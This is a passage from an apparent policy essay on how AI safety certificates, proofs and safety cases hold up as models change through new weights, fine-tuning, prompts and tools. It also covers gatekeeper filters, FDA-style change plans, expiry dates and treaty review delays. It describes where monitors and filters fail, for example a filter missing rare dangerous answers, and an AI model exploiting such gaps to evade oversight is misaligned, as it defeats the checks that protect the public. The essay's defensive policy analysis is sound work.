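
| Change | A proof about the model | A safety case based on tests |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | No longer applies | The tests need repeating, but evidence about buildings and networks may still hold |
| Further training by a customer | No longer applies | The tests need repeating, especially those of refusals |
| New system prompt | Holds if it covers every possible input | Doubtful if the tests used a different prompt |
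| New tools | The limit on the outputs holds, but the world model may be out of date | Claims about what the model can reach no longer hold |

New weights are the clearest case of a change that invalidates a certificate, because the model's fingerprint no longer matches it. But some of the evidence still applies. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 but chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A safety case could separate its claims in the same way, so that reviewers could focus on the ones the new version had put in doubt.

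Further training by a customer is easier to overlook. A business can train a model on its own documents and save the result as a small file of adjustments, which the computer loads with the original weights. A fingerprint of the original weights would still match the certificate, so the security processor would have to fingerprint everything the chip loads.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts at the start of every conversation with a model. A bank might tell a model to discuss only mortgages, and a school might tell the same model to be a patient chemistry tutor. Tests run with the bank's prompt provide little evidence of how far the tutor will go in explaining toxic compounds. A proof that covered every input would still hold under a new prompt, but researchers usually prove limits for a narrow range of inputs, and a new prompt can put the model's input outside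 that range.

Tools change what a model's outputs can do. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* for its Claude apps announced that US subscribers could link their bank accounts and that Claude could send files to connected apps. The company also began offering business customers a version that can see a user's screen and work in their desktop programs. It announced all of these separately from its model launches. A safety case for a model that could only write text would not cover one that can click buttons in an accounting program, even with identical weights. Yet a treaty could not treat every software update as a new system, because customers who choose the "Latest" version of the Claude desktop app get an update about once a day.

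One set of weights can also become two products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only verified organisations can use Mythos. A certificate that named only the weights would cover both. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the guarantee to the AI agent together with its surrounding hardware and software. Under that approach, inspectors would also need a fingerprint of the safeguards and a record of who may use the version without them.

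A certificate can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to step in. If people get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old record is no longer a good guide to the risk. Similarly, in September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. That reason would apply equally to new models and those already in use.

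### A fixed gatekeeper around a changing model

A proof about a gatekeeper remains valid when the model is replaced. For a DNA synthesiser, this would remove most of the problem of model turnover, because the list of forbidden sequences does not depend on which model designed the order.

A chatbot's gatekeeper is itself a trained model, and developers change it too. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, and they allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before and block less by mistake (Goel, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*). A company could freeze its safeguards to keep a certificate valid, but then it couldn't fix their mistakes.

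A gatekeeper that was good enough for one model may also be too weak for the next. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous answer in a thousand. This does little harm while the model's dangerous answers are mostly wrong, but if the next model's answers are correct, the same filter lets through working instructions. The certificate would therefore have to state how capable a model the gatekeeper is meant to contain.

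### Pre-agreed changes in US medical devices

American regulators already have a way to deal with software that keeps changing. The maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This works better for a metal implant than for software that its maker wants to retrain on new data. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects and how the maker will carry out and test each one, and it assesses the risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

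Suppose a program looks for eye disease in photographs from one type of camera. Its plan might let the maker retrain it for a second camera and release the new version only if that version finds at least 90% of the diseased eyes in 2,000 photographs that doctors have labelled and the program has never seen. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to look for a different disease.

An AI agreement could copy this for small updates. For example, a developer might be free to retrain a certified model on recent news if the new version passed the same safety tests. But the FDA can set a pass mark because the program does one task and doctors know the right answers. A general model can acquire an ability that nobody anticipated when writing the plan. The plan would therefore need an upper limit as well as a pass mark, and a version that scored much higher than its predecessor on tests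 of dangerous abilities would need a full review.

Anthropic has already drawn a rough line of this kind. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on improving future models, but only if the new model "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company can apply that phrase to its own models, but under a treaty each government would have a reason to find that its companies' models fell just short of the frontier, so negotiators would have to replace the phrase with test scores.

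### Expiry dates

An expiry date on each certificate is the simplest protection against changes that no one reports, such as a new method of attack. Six months would be a reasonable starting point, since Anthropic already reviews its risks at least that often. A model that stayed in service for 12 to 14 months would need one or two renewals.

For expiry to have consequences, a model's service has to stop when its certificate runs out. Businesses build products on these models, and Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires one. To give similar notice, inspectors would need to announce a refusal to renew about two months before the certificate ran out, so they would have to start the renewal review soon after issuing it. An expiry date would have almost no effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

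### Reusing a proof for the next version

If a new version differs only slightly from the old one, most of a proof may survive. The small network described earlier, with two inputs between 0 and 1, shows how. Its output was max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), and the proof that it never exceeds 1.5 had two cases. Suppose further training changes the network to

y = max(0, 1.1x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

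In the first case, where x1 is at least as large as x2, the argument still works, and the limit rises from 1 to 1.1. The second case, where x1 is smaller, no longer works as written. The old proof relied on the first term being zero, but if x1 is 0.9 and x2 is 0.95, the first term is 0.04. The prover has to split this case in two:

- If x2 is at least 1.1x1, the first term is zero and y is at most 1.
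- If x2 is less than 1.1x1, both terms are positive and they add up to 0.1x1, which is at most 0.1.

The new limit is 1.1, still below 1.5. The prover kept one case and repaired the other. In a proof with a billion cases, this could save most of the search, but the checking would still have to be done.

The method saves work only if the two versions have the same structure. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, its internal units do not correspond to the old ones, so the old cases are useless. For now, the method would mainly help with gatekeepers and monitoring equipment.

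If a new model goes into the same test cluster, its safety case can also reuse evidence such as the network diagram and scans. But the developer would have to repeat the long agent trials for every version, and reviewers would have to ask again whether the people who attacked the old model were skilled enough to attack the new one.

### The cost of waiting

If each review took 90 days, then at one launch every 23 days an inspectorate would have about four of Anthropic's models under review at any time, in addition to any from other companies. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1, so a 90-day review of Fable 5.1 would have ended after its successor was ready.

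The main objection to such a queue is that it would put the companies and countries that follow the rules at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, favours slowing AI development but thinks stopping it is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a 90-day wait that applied only to American companies could use up a quarter to half of their lead over China. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a different complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thinks that rules aimed at the few laboratories rich enough to employ many lawyers would let those laboratories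 write the rules and shut others out, and he objects that Amodei doesn't say who would control the regulators.

How much a company loses depends on what the review delays. If it delays only the public release, the company can work on its next model in the meantime, so every product arrives 90 days late but the company does not fall further behind with each one. If the company may not use a model to build the next until the review ends, each generation adds another delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei has asked Congress for this second kind of wait. A new model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

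People who want a slower pace see this delay as the purpose of the rule. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the non-profit research group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If models improve twice as fast and tests do not, each new model is released with less scrutiny than the one before. Amodei wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He would let the authorities block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to a verified-AI requirement.

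The two views conflict less under a treaty than under a national law. If American and Chinese developers all waited 90 days and each side could confirm that the other had waited, neither would fall behind. The objection is strongest when only some developers wait, as in late 2026, when Google launched several models while Anthropic was holding back.

A slower pace also helps only if reviewers use the time well. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write rules that a determined company could not game. He argues that Anthropic already writes one document for California's law and another that it takes more seriously. An inspectorate that receives a new file every few weeks would be easier to satisfy with paperwork than one with time to rerun the tests.

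The 1968 nuclear rules require the IAEA to finish a design review "promptly" without setting a number of days, which is tolerable for a plant that takes years to build. An AI agreement would need a deadline and a rule for when the inspectors miss it. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, developers would gain by submitting enormous files late. If the model stayed blocked, a government could delay a rival's products by keeping the inspectorate short of staff. The agreement could instead let the developer release the model to a limited group of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while requiring the weights to stay on the developer's own servers until the review ended.
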